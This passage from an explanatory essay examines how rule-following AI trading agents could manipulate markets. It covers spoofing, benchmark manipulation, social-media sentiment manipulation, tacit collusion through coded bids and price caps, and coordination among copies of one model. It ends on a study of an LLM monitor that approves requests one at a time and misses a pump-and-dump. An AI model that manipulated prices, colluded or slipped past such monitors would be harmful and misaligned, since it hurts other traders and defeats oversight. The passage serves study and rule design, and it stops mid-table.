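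Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. One is to make the machine leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to update the goal regularly, so that it always covers the attributes people currently care about most. This works if the machine does not waste resources and does not change the world too quickly for people to respond. The speed condition is hard to meet in financial markets. Coscia's program completed a cycle of spoofing in under a second, whereas FERC took months to revise its rules in California.

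### The same order with a different purpose

Even if a rule writer knew every trading technique, some would be harmful only in certain circumstances. *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation* (Kyle and Viswanathan, 2008) proposes to count a strategy as illegal manipulation only if the trader intends a scheme that both makes prices less accurate and makes it harder for others to trade. A trader with private information may make other people more reluctant to trade, but the paper does not count this as manipulation because the trading makes prices more accurate.

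In a lecture, Kyle and Viswanathan (2009) discussed short selling, the sale of borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. It can protect an investor against a loss or keep buyers from paying too much for a bad company, but it can also destroy a good one. If a fund sells enough shares to push the price down sharply, lenders may take the low price as bad news and refuse the company money it needs. The company then fails, and the fund profits. The fund's orders may be the same whether it believed the company was bad or planned to ruin it.

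Heavy buying just before the market closes can be similarly ambiguous. Some contracts pay out according to the closing price and then expire. An investor who wants to keep the same exposure has to buy the asset itself at the close, which Kyle and Viswanathan consider benign. But the purchases may also raise the closing price and so increase the payout.

Suppose a trader buys 100 units at the close, paying $0.50 per unit more than they are worth, which loses $50 and raises the closing price by $0.30. If the trader also holds expiring contracts on 100 units, the contracts pay $30 more, leaving the trader $20 worse off. If the contracts cover 1,000 units, they pay $300 more and the trader gains $250, even though the exchange sees the same orders in both cases.

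*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) uses this difference to build a test for three things: trades that repeatedly lose money, a price that those trades move, and a larger position that gains from the movement. A trader does not need a large market share to do this, but must be willing to accept the losses. The test replaces part of the question about the trader's purpose with facts that a firm can check in its own accounts. A rule that covers positions as well as orders can therefore distinguish cases that a rule about orders alone cannot.

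But the test has limits. Traders may accept a loss for honest reasons, such as an urgent need for cash, and Ledgerwood and Carpenter concede that a trader can always try to explain a suspicious loss as rational. They also count a profitable trade as a loss if the trader knowingly passed up a better one, but it is difficult to prove that the trader did so. An outside investigator may also be unable to see the positions that gained from the loss.

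Some harms come from many agents together, as with the power exports from California, so even someone who knows everything about one agent cannot see them. Limits on individual agents can prevent a combined harm, but they may have to be very strict. If 20 agents must never hold more than half the supply of a good between them, and nobody adds up their holdings, each agent must be limited to 2.5 percent. That limit would also block many harmless purchases.

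### The trouble with banning artificial prices

A rule writer could respond to these gaps by banning the harm itself, as US commodity law does by prohibiting artificial prices. Ledgerwood and Carpenter explain that under the original form of this ban, an accuser has to prove that the trader could create an artificial price and intended to, that such a price existed, and that the trader caused it.

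The ban covers corners, spoofing and schemes that nobody has invented yet. But applying it requires an estimate of what the price would have been without the trader's conduct, which nobody observes. In a survey of commodity manipulation, the economist Pirrong writes that a genuine manipulation distorts prices "rather than merely moves them". Suppose an agent buys 500 units and the price rises from 100 to 104. The new price is more accurate than the old one if the agent bought because it had learned of a crop failure, but misleading if it bought to prepare a squeeze.

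Statistical tests of market efficiency can also miss manipulation. They check whether anyone could have predicted price changes from the available information. Kyle and Viswanathan point out that prices during a squeeze may correctly reflect the chance of a squeeze at every moment. The market would then pass the test even though its prices gave producers and buyers the wrong signals.

Regulators have found the ban on manipulation hard to enforce. Bart Chilton, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, said in 2010 that the agency had successfully prosecuted manipulation only once in 35 years. *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) describes a later case in which a court rejected the CFTC's attempt to rely on a trader's intent without also proving that the price was artificial or the market inefficient.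 The article is about manipulation through real trades, without false statements or fictitious deals, and a rule-bound agent would probably manipulate a market in this way.

Since 2010 the CFTC has also had a rule against fraud, which does not require proof of an artificial price. Ledgerwood and Carpenter argue that deliberately loss-making trades count as fraud, because they give other traders false information about what the asset is worth. Fraud is harder to argue when an agent buys at a good price and refuses to sell cheaply.

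The writer of an agent's rules therefore has to choose between rules that software can check and rules that cover every case. Software can compare a bid with a limit of 105 before the order goes out, but the limit covers only overbidding. A ban on artificial prices covers every case, but software cannot check an order against a price that nobody knows. The agent could estimate that price, but a strict check against the estimate would also block many honest trades, because they move prices too.

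### When rules can be enough

One way out of the dilemma is to list what the agent may do instead of what it may not. Yudkowsky recommends this for AI systems in general. Suppose an agent may buy or sell one, two or three units in either of two markets, or do nothing. It then has 13 possible actions per round and 371,293 possible sequences over five rounds, which a computer can easily check against a simulated market. Over 20 rounds there are about 19 billion trillion sequences, too many to check one by one.

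A rule set can rule out a particular harm, without anyone checking every possible sequence of actions, if it limits something that the harm always requires. For example, an agent that can buy at most three units a round can buy no more than 60 in 20 rounds, so it cannot corner a market of 10,000 units. A list of permitted types of action is not enough by itself, because almost any list would include buying grain and buying futures, which an agent can combine to corner the market.

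Such limits also make the agent less useful. An agent that may buy only 60 units cannot handle a large order for its owner, and one that may not sell short cannot use that method to protect its owner against a fall in price. A limit on one agent does not cap what its copies can buy in total, so 200 of these agents could together buy the whole supply.

Standards are another way to deal with gaps. A rule fixes in advance what an agent may not do, while a standard states an aim, such as "do not manipulate prices", and leaves people to judge later how it applies. The clause against gaming in California's power market was a standard, and FERC's staff used it against practices that no specific rule had named.

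Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to write than standards but less to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for judges afterwards. Suppose a rule costs $500,000 to write and almost nothing to apply, while a standard costs $20,000 to write and $50 each time a lawyer applies it. The rule becomes cheaper after 9,600 decisions, and a fast trading agent may make that many in a day.

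Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can work out cheaply what it requires. Under a standard, they have to guess what a judge will decide later. This is a serious problem for a reinforcement-learning agent, which cannot read the standard. A language-model agent can read it and might apply it for a few cents, which would considerably change Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards. But its interpretation may differ from a judge's, and if its goal is profit, it has a reason to prefer a lenient one. A standard also does little to prevent harm if nobody examines the agent's conduct until the harm is done.

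It may be enough for rules to make harmful plans unprofitable, even if they don't cover every one. Suppose an agent can gain $1,840 from a squeeze and the authorities detect one squeeze in ten. A penalty above $18,400 would then make squeezes lose money on average. Some measures, such as the Treasury's promise to sell more of a scarce security, reduce the profit from many techniques at once.

This argument holds only if the agent takes the penalty into account. A reinforcement-learning agent that trained in a simulated market without fines has learned nothing about them. The rule writer also has to estimate the gain and the chance of detection, and both are uncertain for a strategy that nobody has seen before.

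### A simulation of firms that learn the rules

Rules that are easy to check may also be easier to exploit, because firms can see exactly where the limit lies. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) tested this idea in a simulated market for goods that could harm consumers. A firm complied with the law if its risk level was at or below a threshold. Firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned through a simple kind of reinforcement learning and could also copy successful rivals.

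The study compared five kinds of regulation, running each 30 times with 80 firms and 240 periods per run. It measured how many firms ended up just inside the legal limit and used an artificial scale to measure how much harm consumers suffered.

| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rule that never changes | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rule that never changes | 41.1% | 0.202 |
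| Precise rule with regular updates | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise rule with a regulator that also learns | 38.2% | 0.183 |
| Precise rule with updates, randomised audits and a check on harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

With the precise rule, more firms stayed close to the limit and consumers suffered more harm. Regular updates reduced the harm slightly but had no clear effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. The learning regulator did better on both counts but changed its rules far more often than any other.

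The last design reduced both measures without increasing the expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from a check that triggered a review when a firm's conduct appeared to hurt consumers. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with the full design, 0.179 without randomised audits and 0.197 without the check. Even under the full design, firms chose strategies at or beyond the edge of the rules about 80 percent of the time, down from 87 percent under the precise rule alone.

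The study also shows that a regulator could easily misread such data. When the rule became precise, the share of firms that appeared to be just inside the limit rose from 28.1 to 40.3 percent. The true share rose only from 36.7 to 41.1 percent, and better measurement accounted for much of the apparent increase.

These results show that precise rules can encourage such behaviour under He's assumptions, but not how often they do so in practice. He chose the costs and harms of each strategy rather than estimating them from real firms. The model also assumes that precise rules help firms adjust faster and copy each other more, and it links precision directly to the harm that loopholes cause. These assumptions produce part of the increase in harm.

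Besides using loopholes, some firms broke the rule outright, and their share rose from 22.3 to 27.1 percent when the rule became precise. In two further tests, one with lower penalties and one with higher, firms chose to violate the precise rule openly about half the time. The results therefore partly reflect weak enforcement, which calls for a different remedy from a gap in the rules.

The check on harm would also be harder to reproduce in a financial market. The simulated regulator had a direct measure of harm, although it was noisy and partly delayed. To measure the harm from a squeeze, a real regulator would first have to estimate what the price would have been without it.

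## How agents that obey the rules can coordinate without an agreement

A limit on each trader's position could stop one agent from repeating the corner described earlier, in which it held 80 of the 100 units in existence and 60 futures, but two agents could still each take half of that position. Suppose the limit is 50 units and 50 futures. Each agent can buy 40 units at 102 and 30 futures at 100 without breaking the rule, and the futures sellers still have to buy 40 units from them.

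Neither agent can squeeze these buyers alone, because the other owns enough units to supply them all. The price stays high only if both agents hold back units.

### Why restraint needs enforcement

Suppose both agents ask 150. Each sells 20 units and keeps 20, which are worth 100 each afterwards. The units it receives through its futures cost 100 and are worth 100, so they add nothing. Each agent earns:

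20 × (150 − 102) + 20 × (100 − 102) = 920

An agent that asks 149 instead sells all 40 of its units:

40 × (149 − 102) = 1,880

The other agent sells nothing and loses 80. If this happens only once, each agent does better by undercutting. They would keep undercutting each other until the price was close to 100, and both would lose money because they had paid 102.

Sharing can last if the opportunity keeps returning, for example in every delivery season, because an agent that undercuts the others risks its later profits. How much those profits matter depends on the discount factor δ, which is the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. It reflects both interest and the chance of another round. If interest is 2 percent per round and the chance of another round is 60 percent, δ is 0.6 / 1.02, or about 0.59.

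Suppose that undercutting ends all later profit, because neither agent will pay for another corner if it expects a price war. Sharing in every round is worth:

920 + 920δ + 920δ² + … = 920 / (1 − δ)

Sharing therefore holds if:

920 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,880

920 ≥ 1,880 − 1,880δ

δ ≥ 960 / 1,880 ≈ 0.51

Sharing is worth about 2,234 when there is a 60 percent chance of another round, so neither agent undercuts. If the chance falls to 50 percent, the value of sharing drops to about 1,805 and both agents undercut.

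The result also depends on how quickly and how long the rival responds.

| Response to undercutting | Lowest discount factor at which sharing holds |
|---|---|
| All later profit ends at once | 0.51 |
| No profit for two rounds, then sharing resumes | 0.64 |
| No profit for one round, then sharing resumes | None |
| The agent undercuts for two rounds before all profit ends | 0.71 |

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), the economist Harrington says that such a punishment must be severe enough to deter undercutting and that the rivals must find it worth carrying out. In the example it costs the rival nothing, because an agent that expects a price war has no reason to buy units at 102.

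The developer of a reinforcement-learning agent usually sets its discount factor before training, often close to 1. A lower value would make the agent less inclined to protect a shared high price, but also worse at honest plans that take time to pay off.

The condition does not explain how the agents start sharing. Sharing at 140 or 130 would also hold at a discount factor of about 0.52, so they still have to settle on a price. They may do so by trial and error, which Harrington notes had happened in very simplified settings. Messages hidden in bids, a price cap or a common design could also help them, and none of these requires breaking a simple rule.

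### Bids that carry messages

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies in 1994. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) examines a sale of mobile phone licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The FCC offered 1,479 licences, three in each of 493 numbered markets, and kept bidding open on all of them until a round passed without a new bid. After each round it published every bid and the bidder's name. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so a bidder could put a market's number in the last three digits at almost no cost.

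The phone companies US West and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, US West bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid, $287,000, since round 24. The last three digits of US West's bid matched Rochester's market number. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to recover Waterloo, and it then bid for Rochester again. US West responded by bidding $62,378 in Marshalltown, Iowa, where McLeod also had the highest bid. McLeod recovered Marshalltown but stopped bidding for Rochester, which US West won for $1,059,000.

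Bidders could also retaliate without a code. While NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had been the highest bidder for more than 100 rounds. NextWave raised its bid by $256,000 to recover Harrisburg and gave up Canton.

Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of signalling, 19 of them successful. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but they won about 40 percent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the licences open to firms of any size, the six paid an average of $2.52 per person covered, and the other bidders paid $4.34. After adjusting for differences between markets, Cramton and Schwartz put the two prices at $3.06 and $4.41.

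Signalling may not explain this gap, since the six bidders may have differed from the rest in other ways. The licences that bidders won directly through a signal were not much cheaper than expected. Two estimates put the loss on them at $12.3 million and $17.5 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the threat of retaliation had a larger effect, because it could deter rivals from bidding on licences even where nobody had to retaliate.

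In November 1998 the US Department of Justice sued three bidders, Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century, arguing that some coded bids had led to real agreements (*Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices*, 1998). The head of its antitrust division called the coded invitations "as clear and unmistakable as those traditionally made in person or by phone".

The department described one exchange in *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.* (1998). Omnipoint and NextWave both wanted Toledo, Ohio, which was market 444. Omnipoint bid $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury, two licences that NextWave also wanted. It withdrew both bids, then repeated them at slightly lower prices that also ended in 444. NextWave outbid it in both places and stopped bidding for Toledo, although the department said NextWave would have paid more than Omnipoint did. Omnipoint then stopped bidding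 for Lancaster and Salisbury.

Mercury had told the FCC that the agency's rules prohibited neither trailing numbers nor retaliatory bids, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless. The Justice Department argued that the rules did not authorise coded bids, which is not the same as prohibiting them. All three firms agreed to settlements that barred them from using such codes in future FCC auctions. A trading agent could therefore expose its owner to a charge of illegal agreement even if it followed every auction rule and never contacted a rival directly.

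Starting with its sixteenth auction, the FCC also made bidders choose from a menu of amounts instead of typing in their own (Bajari and Yeo, 2008, *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*). A menu of nine amounts lets a bidder send one of at most nine messages with each bid, compared with one of 1,000 when the bidder can choose any last three digits.

The menu did not stop retaliation, because bidders could still choose which licences to bid for. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile for Hawaii, where T-Mobile had held the highest bid since round 55. T-Mobile immediately bid for Hawaii again, and in the same round it bid for Columbia, Missouri, for the only time in the auction. Cavalier had held the highest bid there. Cavalier regained the highest bid for Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

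In 2008 the FCC hid bidders' names until the auction was over, which made it harder for bidders to know whom to punish. In 2006 it had decided to limit information only if its measure of competition was below 3, and the measure was 3.04. Bajari and Yeo compared bidding in four large auctions and found signs that the new rules had limited tacit collusion, though the licences and the industry had also changed. The phone company MetroPCS argued that hiding names hurt small firms, which relied on the identities of other bidders to reassure their lenders about what the licences were worth.

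A trading agent can signal to rivals through the size, price or timing of its orders. A reinforcement-learning agent might develop these signals without anyone designing them, if certain orders tended to make rivals back off. An exchange could make signalling harder by rounding order sizes and hiding traders' names, but an agent could still retaliate by entering a market that its rival depends on.

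### A price cap on which sellers settle

Sellers may also be able to coordinate without messages if the rules suggest a price. The two agents could coordinate on many prices, and each might pick a different one. If the rules cap asking prices at 140, then 140 is an obvious choice for both. Economists call such a price a focal point, an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to choose it too.

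Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, looked for this effect in the US credit card market of the 1980s, when many states capped the interest rate issuers could charge. They reported in the summary of an earlier version that well over half of the issuers facing a cap charged exactly the maximum rate.

A bank can charge the maximum rate without colluding. If the ceiling is 18 percent, a bank that would charge 20 percent under competition has to come down to 18, so the ceiling binds. But a bank that charges 18 percent when it would otherwise charge 16 may be using the ceiling as a target. Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to separate the two cases. They concluded that tacit collusion at ceilings that did not bind was widespread in the early 1980s, and that it became harder to sustain by the end of the decade as the market became national.

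Similar evidence comes from Canadian petrol stations. Giberson's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* summarises a study that associated price ceilings with prices 1 to 1.2 cents a litre higher. But the researchers had no data on individual firms and could not confirm that the firms were colluding.

Laboratory experiments have not reproduced the effect. *Price ceilings as focal points* (2009) tested and rejected it in simulated markets with human participants. *Collusion through price ceilings* (2011) then used conditions designed to make the effect as likely as possible. Collusion was just as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and the one-period Nash equilibrium predicted prices fairly well. The paper suggests that researchers may need to reinterpret the field studies. But banks and petrol stations face the same rivals for years, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory, and trading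 software may behave differently from both these firms and the human participants.

A cap also reduces what the agents can gain. The table applies different caps to the two-agent corner.

| Cap on the asking price | Profit per agent from sharing at the cap | Profit from undercutting by 1 | Lowest discount factor at which sharing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 920 | 1,880 | 0.51 |
| 120 | 320 | 680 | 0.53 |
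| 110 | 120 | 280 | 0.57 |
| 105 | 20 | 80 | 0.75 |

The agents only break even at a cap of 104. A cap far above the competitive price therefore carries the most risk, because it removes little profit and still gives sellers a price to aim for. But a very tight cap can drive supply elsewhere during a real shortage, as happened in California.

### Copies of the same model

A position limit applies to each named trader, and a ban on impersonation ensures that each trader uses its own name. An exchange can enforce both rules without learning that two traders are using the same model.

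Suppose two investors who have never met give the same instructions to two copies of one language model. Both copies see units on sale at 102 and futures at 100, and each buys 40 units and 30 futures. Together they now hold the position needed for a squeeze, although neither looked for a partner.

Both copies work from the same data when they sell. If they always choose the same price, one can never undercut the other. They either both ask 150 and earn 920 each, or both ask 149 and earn 900 each. An agent that knows this has a reason to ask 150 even if there will never be another round.

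This works only if the copies match almost perfectly. Suppose an agent expects its copy to make the same choice with probability q:

Value of asking 150: 920q − 80(1 − q)

Value of asking 149: 900q + 1,880(1 − q)

Asking 150 is better only if q is at least 0.99. Real copies may choose differently more than 1% of the time, because their owners give them different instructions and many models choose their words partly at random. Standard game theory also treats the other agent's choice as fixed, and an agent that reasons this way would undercut even a perfect copy.

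But copies of the same model may ask the same high price without reasoning about each other. The model may tend to ask for 50 percent more than a good is worth whenever buyers are desperate, so every copy asks 150 for a good worth 100. This is not tacit collusion, because nothing enforces the high price. A different agent with enough units could take all the sales by asking 149.

### Steinhardt and Caxton

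A real case resembles the two-agent corner. In December 1994 the Justice Department accused two investment managers, Steinhardt Management Company and Caxton Corporation, of together causing the shortage of the April 1991 two-year Treasury notes described earlier. The Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal, printed the complaint.

The department alleged that by mid-May 1991 the two firms had a combined position of almost $20 billion in an issue of about $12 billion. A position can exceed the supply because traders borrow notes and sell them. If the firms own 100 notes, lend 60 to short sellers and then buy those 60 back, they have a position of 160 notes, and the short sellers owe them 60.

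According to the department, the firms began to hold notes back on 23 May, the day after the Treasury auctioned its next two-year notes, the issue in which Salomon was involved. Until then, the Treasury might have sold more of the April notes instead and ended the shortage. Steinhardt told its dealer to lend its notes only if it could borrow cash against them below a certain interest rate, and at times not to lend them to short sellers at all. In August it moved most of its position to the dealer that already financed most of Caxton's. The squeeze lasted until September.

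The department alleged that the two firms had agreed around April to control the supply of notes, told each other how much they held and discussed how to keep notes off the market. It also alleged that they had given each other "tacit assurances" that they would go on holding their notes. The complaint rested on this alleged agreement, not on any breach of the 35 percent auction limit or on the firms merely acting alike. The firms knew each other well, since Caxton's chairman had been president of Steinhardt for about a year from January 1990.

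Steinhardt and Caxton settled without admitting the allegations. Steinhardt paid $40 million and Caxton paid $36 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department, SEC Announce That Steinhardt and Caxton Will Pay $76 Million* (1994). Together they also paid $34 million towards a $100 million settlement of private lawsuits, and Salomon paid the rest, according to American Banker's *Salomon, funds to pay $100 million over 'squeeze'*.

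The department brought its case under the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion. In a passage that Harrington quotes, the judge Richard Posner wrote that this law does not require sellers to compete and "just forbids their agreeing or conspiring not to compete". The settlement likewise barred Steinhardt and Caxton from agreeing with others to hold notes back, even through an informal or implied understanding, but left each firm free to decide alone when to sell or lend its own notes. Harrington argues that programs that learned to collude without human involvement would not break the law as it stood when he wrote.

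## Testing a single agent for manipulation

Working through the rules on paper shows only what an agent could do. A developer can first let it trade in a simulated market to see how it actually behaves. The developer can also rerun the same simulated day without the suspected conduct, which a court deciding whether a price was artificial cannot do.

### The test procedure

1. Build a market in which the agent's orders can move prices, and include traders who learn from prices and from the order book. Give the agent everything it will have in real use, such as futures or contracts outside the market.
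2. Train the agent with all its rules active or, if it is a language-model agent, prompt it with them.
3. Run the market many times. Then repeat each run with the same random events, but take away the agent's means of influencing others.
4. Compare prices, their distance from the asset's true value and the other traders' profits between the two sets of runs.
5. If the agent's conduct harms others, add a rule and return to step 2. The agent has to train again, because otherwise the test shows only that the rule blocks the old plan.

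In step 2, code outside the agent should enforce every rule that software can check. A language-model agent may ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the released code of seven academic trading systems built on language models and found that none enforced a position limit outside the model.

The comparison in step 3 works better if it keeps the agent's real trades and removes only the suspected means of influence, such as orders it cancels or messages it sends. Removing the agent altogether would count the ordinary price effect of an honest purchase as harm.

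The test can detect manipulation only if the market responds to the agent's trades. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trained an arbitrageur, a "manipulator" and a herd-follower on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. The manipulator earned a bonus for trading a lot, and the herd-follower for following recent price movements. The herd-follower had the most spells of heavy losses, though they were short, and the manipulator had the fewest but longest.

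These results describe how three trading styles perform, based on one training run per configuration. Each agent traded alone against recorded prices, which do not react to its orders, so the manipulator could not manipulate the market. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose a shared simulated order book as the next step.

### False orders and the traders who believe them

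Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a market that responds to the spoofer's orders. The spoofer was a fixed program, so the experiment shows when spoofing works but not whether an agent would learn to spoof.

The market had 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each arrived about 50 times per session, saw an imprecise estimate of the asset's true value and placed an order for one unit. Some traders ignored the order book, while the others used it to estimate how likely an order at each price was to succeed, then chose the price with the highest expected gain.

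Suppose such a trader thinks a unit is worth 110. A bid of 100 seems to have a 60 percent chance of success, for an expected gain of 6. A bid of 103 seems to have an 80 percent chance, for an expected gain of 5.6, so the trader bids 100. Then a spoofer places a large order to buy at 101 and nobody sells to it, which makes bids of 101 or less look less likely to succeed. If the estimated chance for a bid of 100 falls to 30 percent, its expected gain falls to 3, and the trader bids 103 instead. Sellers who see the same order conclude that buyers are keen and raise their asking prices.

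Wang and Wellman's spoofer kept an order for 200 units just below the highest real bid. The real orders on one side of the book averaged only 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. The spoofer moved its order whenever the highest bid changed, and in the model it could do so instantly, so nobody ever sold to it. Coscia's program was fast, but someone could still have accepted its false orders.

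Each setting had 20,000 pairs of simulated runs, one run with the spoofer and one without. In both runs of a pair, traders arrived at the same times and received the same information. The spoofer raised the average price in every setting where some traders read the order book. The rise was less than 0.1 percent, so random movements in the asset's value could easily have hidden it without the pairing.

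Because of the spoofing, traders who read the order book lost money, and those who ignored it gained a smaller amount. Prices also moved further from the asset's true value. The effect was larger in the market with 28 traders. It grew over time where most traders read the book, because they confirmed one another's mistake, and faded where most ignored it.

Wang and Wellman also tested a trader that bought at a low price, spoofed, and then sold at a high price. It earned an average of 206.1 in the smaller market, compared with 201.8 for the same strategy without spoofing. In the larger market, it earned 50.5 instead of 46.3. Most of its profit came from honest trading, so a tester who looked only at profits might have missed the spoofing.

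Finally, the researchers let the ordinary traders change their strategies in response to the spoofer. Fewer of them read the order book, but in most settings some still did because it contained useful information, so spoofing remained possible.

Later work varied the market and the rules. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found spoofing much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in liquid markets, where traders can buy and sell without moving the price much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a follow-up by Wang and Wellman that resembles step 5 of the procedure. In that study, a spoofer could adapt to evade a series of improved detectors, but each adaptation made the spoofing less effective.

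### An agent that learns to move a benchmark

A benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of recent prices, that determines payments on other contracts. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studied an agent that traded in a market and also held contracts tied to a benchmark calculated from that market's trades. In one version, the agent learned its strategy through deep reinforcement learning, which stores what the agent has learned in a neural network.

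The agent can lose money on its trades but gain more on its contracts, as with the heavy buying at the market close described earlier. Suppose the benchmark is the average price of all units traded. Other traders exchange 90 units at 100 each, and the agent buys 10 more at 104 each, though they are also worth 100 each. This raises the benchmark to 100.40. The agent loses 40 on the purchase, but its contracts on 1,000 units pay 400 more than they would have at a benchmark of 100.

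The agent can learn to manipulate without being told how, because its reward adds the profit from trading to the gain on its outside contracts. Training then reinforces bids that lose money on the trade but raise the total. An agent without the contracts would learn to avoid those bids, so a test that leaves the contracts out can miss manipulation that would occur in real use.

The other traders in this experiment followed simple strategies and had no stake in the benchmark. Unlike a spoofer, the agent did not have to mislead them to move the benchmark, because its own trades were included in the average.

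The manipulation reduced the market's total gains from trade and worsened the agent's own trading results. But the agent's contracts paid so much more that, with these payments included, the traders as a group came out ahead. Shearer and Rauterberg conclude that, under natural assumptions, the losers include people outside the market who hold the opposite side of the contracts. Step 4 should therefore count these people's losses too.

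In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman also discuss an agent trained this way, because rules that depend on a trader's intent fit such an agent badly.

### Learning to manipulate without instruction

Later experiments make it more plausible that agents will discover manipulation unprompted. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), by the computer scientist David Byrd, used a market of 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd compared a spoofing strategy with an "honest" version that left out the false orders. The spoofing harmed the fast traders, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a point. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), Byrd writes that this work showed that a capable learning agent could discover spoofing by accident, as the most profitable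 strategy.

*Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for learning algorithms in general. In their model, manipulation arises only when the agent takes individual actions in a particular order, and nobody needs to intend it. They also found that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favour algorithms learning to manipulate.

An agent can manipulate prices even without false orders, contracts or messages if one large trade moves the price less than many small trades of the same total size. Suppose the price starts at 100 and buying one unit raises it by 1, but buying or selling 16 units at once moves it by only 2. An agent buys 16 units one at a time, at prices from 101 to 116, for a total of 1,736. It then sells all 16 at once at 114, receives 1,824 and gains 88. If price changes were proportional to trade size, the sale would push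 the price back to 100 and the agent would lose 136.

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained a reinforcement learning agent in a market with this weakness. The agent was given only the time, the price and its current holdings. Within 500 training episodes of 21 steps, it learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. The researchers then ran the strategy 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility, the size of random price movements. They also calculated a strategy for an agent given an exact description of how the market worked.

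| Volatility | Learner's average profit | Clearly above zero? | Average profit with full knowledge | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | Yes | 0.0023 | Yes |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | Yes | 0.0025 | No |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | No | 0.0048 | No |

The highest level is the most realistic because Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated it from Microsoft's share price. At that level, 1,000 runs were too few to distinguish even the calculated strategy from luck, although it is profitable on average by construction. If the learner's average of 0.0011 is accurate, it would take about 6,000 runs to show it clearly.

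The result is weaker evidence of why the agent bought first than it might seem, because the reward formula gave it credit for buying at each step, apart from any profit. When the researchers reversed the sign in the formula, the agent sold first. In this model, selling first and buying back later is as profitable as buying first and selling later.

### Influence through social media posts

Rules for trading agents mostly cover orders, but an agent that can publish text has another way to move prices. In a 2025 experiment, Byrd gave a learning trader access to a simulated social media feed.

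The learner traded in a simulation that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities from five days. It could hold at most 1,000 shares, long or short. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to trade and the mood of a post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Llama 3.2, a small language model, then wrote the post. A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their overall tone. The learner's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what the mood setting did.

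Byrd ran 180 trials in which both traders were active but the learner could not post, and another 180 in which it could. When the learner could post, its average profit rose by 50 percent, from about $533 to $803, and it rose for seven of the nine securities. The second trader's average loss increased by 14 percent, from about $17.30 to $19.75.

Byrd concludes that the learner used its posts to move prices in its own favour. The design suits the question because the two sets of trials differ only in whether the learner could post. But the learner gained an extra $270 per trial while the second trader lost only an extra $2.45, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, whose owners could not react to a strange price.

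The profits also varied greatly between trials. If the trials are independent, the increase is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Byrd measured the increase over the same hours the learner had trained on, so the result doesn't show whether the strategy would work on another day.

The second trader was also unusually easy to fool, because it followed a fixed rule and could not learn to distrust the feed. It is unclear how a language-model agent would respond. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites one study in which language models copied analyst ratings they had read, and another in which they relied mostly on their own information.

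The experiment suggests that rule writers should test every channel the agent can use, not just its orders. A ban on false information might not help much, because a cheerful post can push the price up even if it contains only opinions.

### Why approving each request can miss the plan

A trading firm might try to stop manipulation by checking each request before it reaches the exchange. *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied such a check on a simulated cryptocurrency exchange, where ten agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 could trade, send messages and create tokens. The researchers assigned the agents roles and told some to carry out a pump-and-dump, in which the owners of an asset talk up its price and then sell. The experiment therefore tests the check rather than the model's own inclination to manipulate.

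In four of the eight runs, another language model reviewed every financial request. It could allow a request, flag it as suspicious or block it, but flagged requests still went to the exchange. The reviewing model received the proposed action, some of the agent's memory and up to five of the agent's own messages, but nothing written by other agents.

The researchers reconstructed one case involving a token called MOON.

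| Cycle | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoldenWhale created the token, kept 35 million units and privately asked CryptoGuru to promote it | Flagged |
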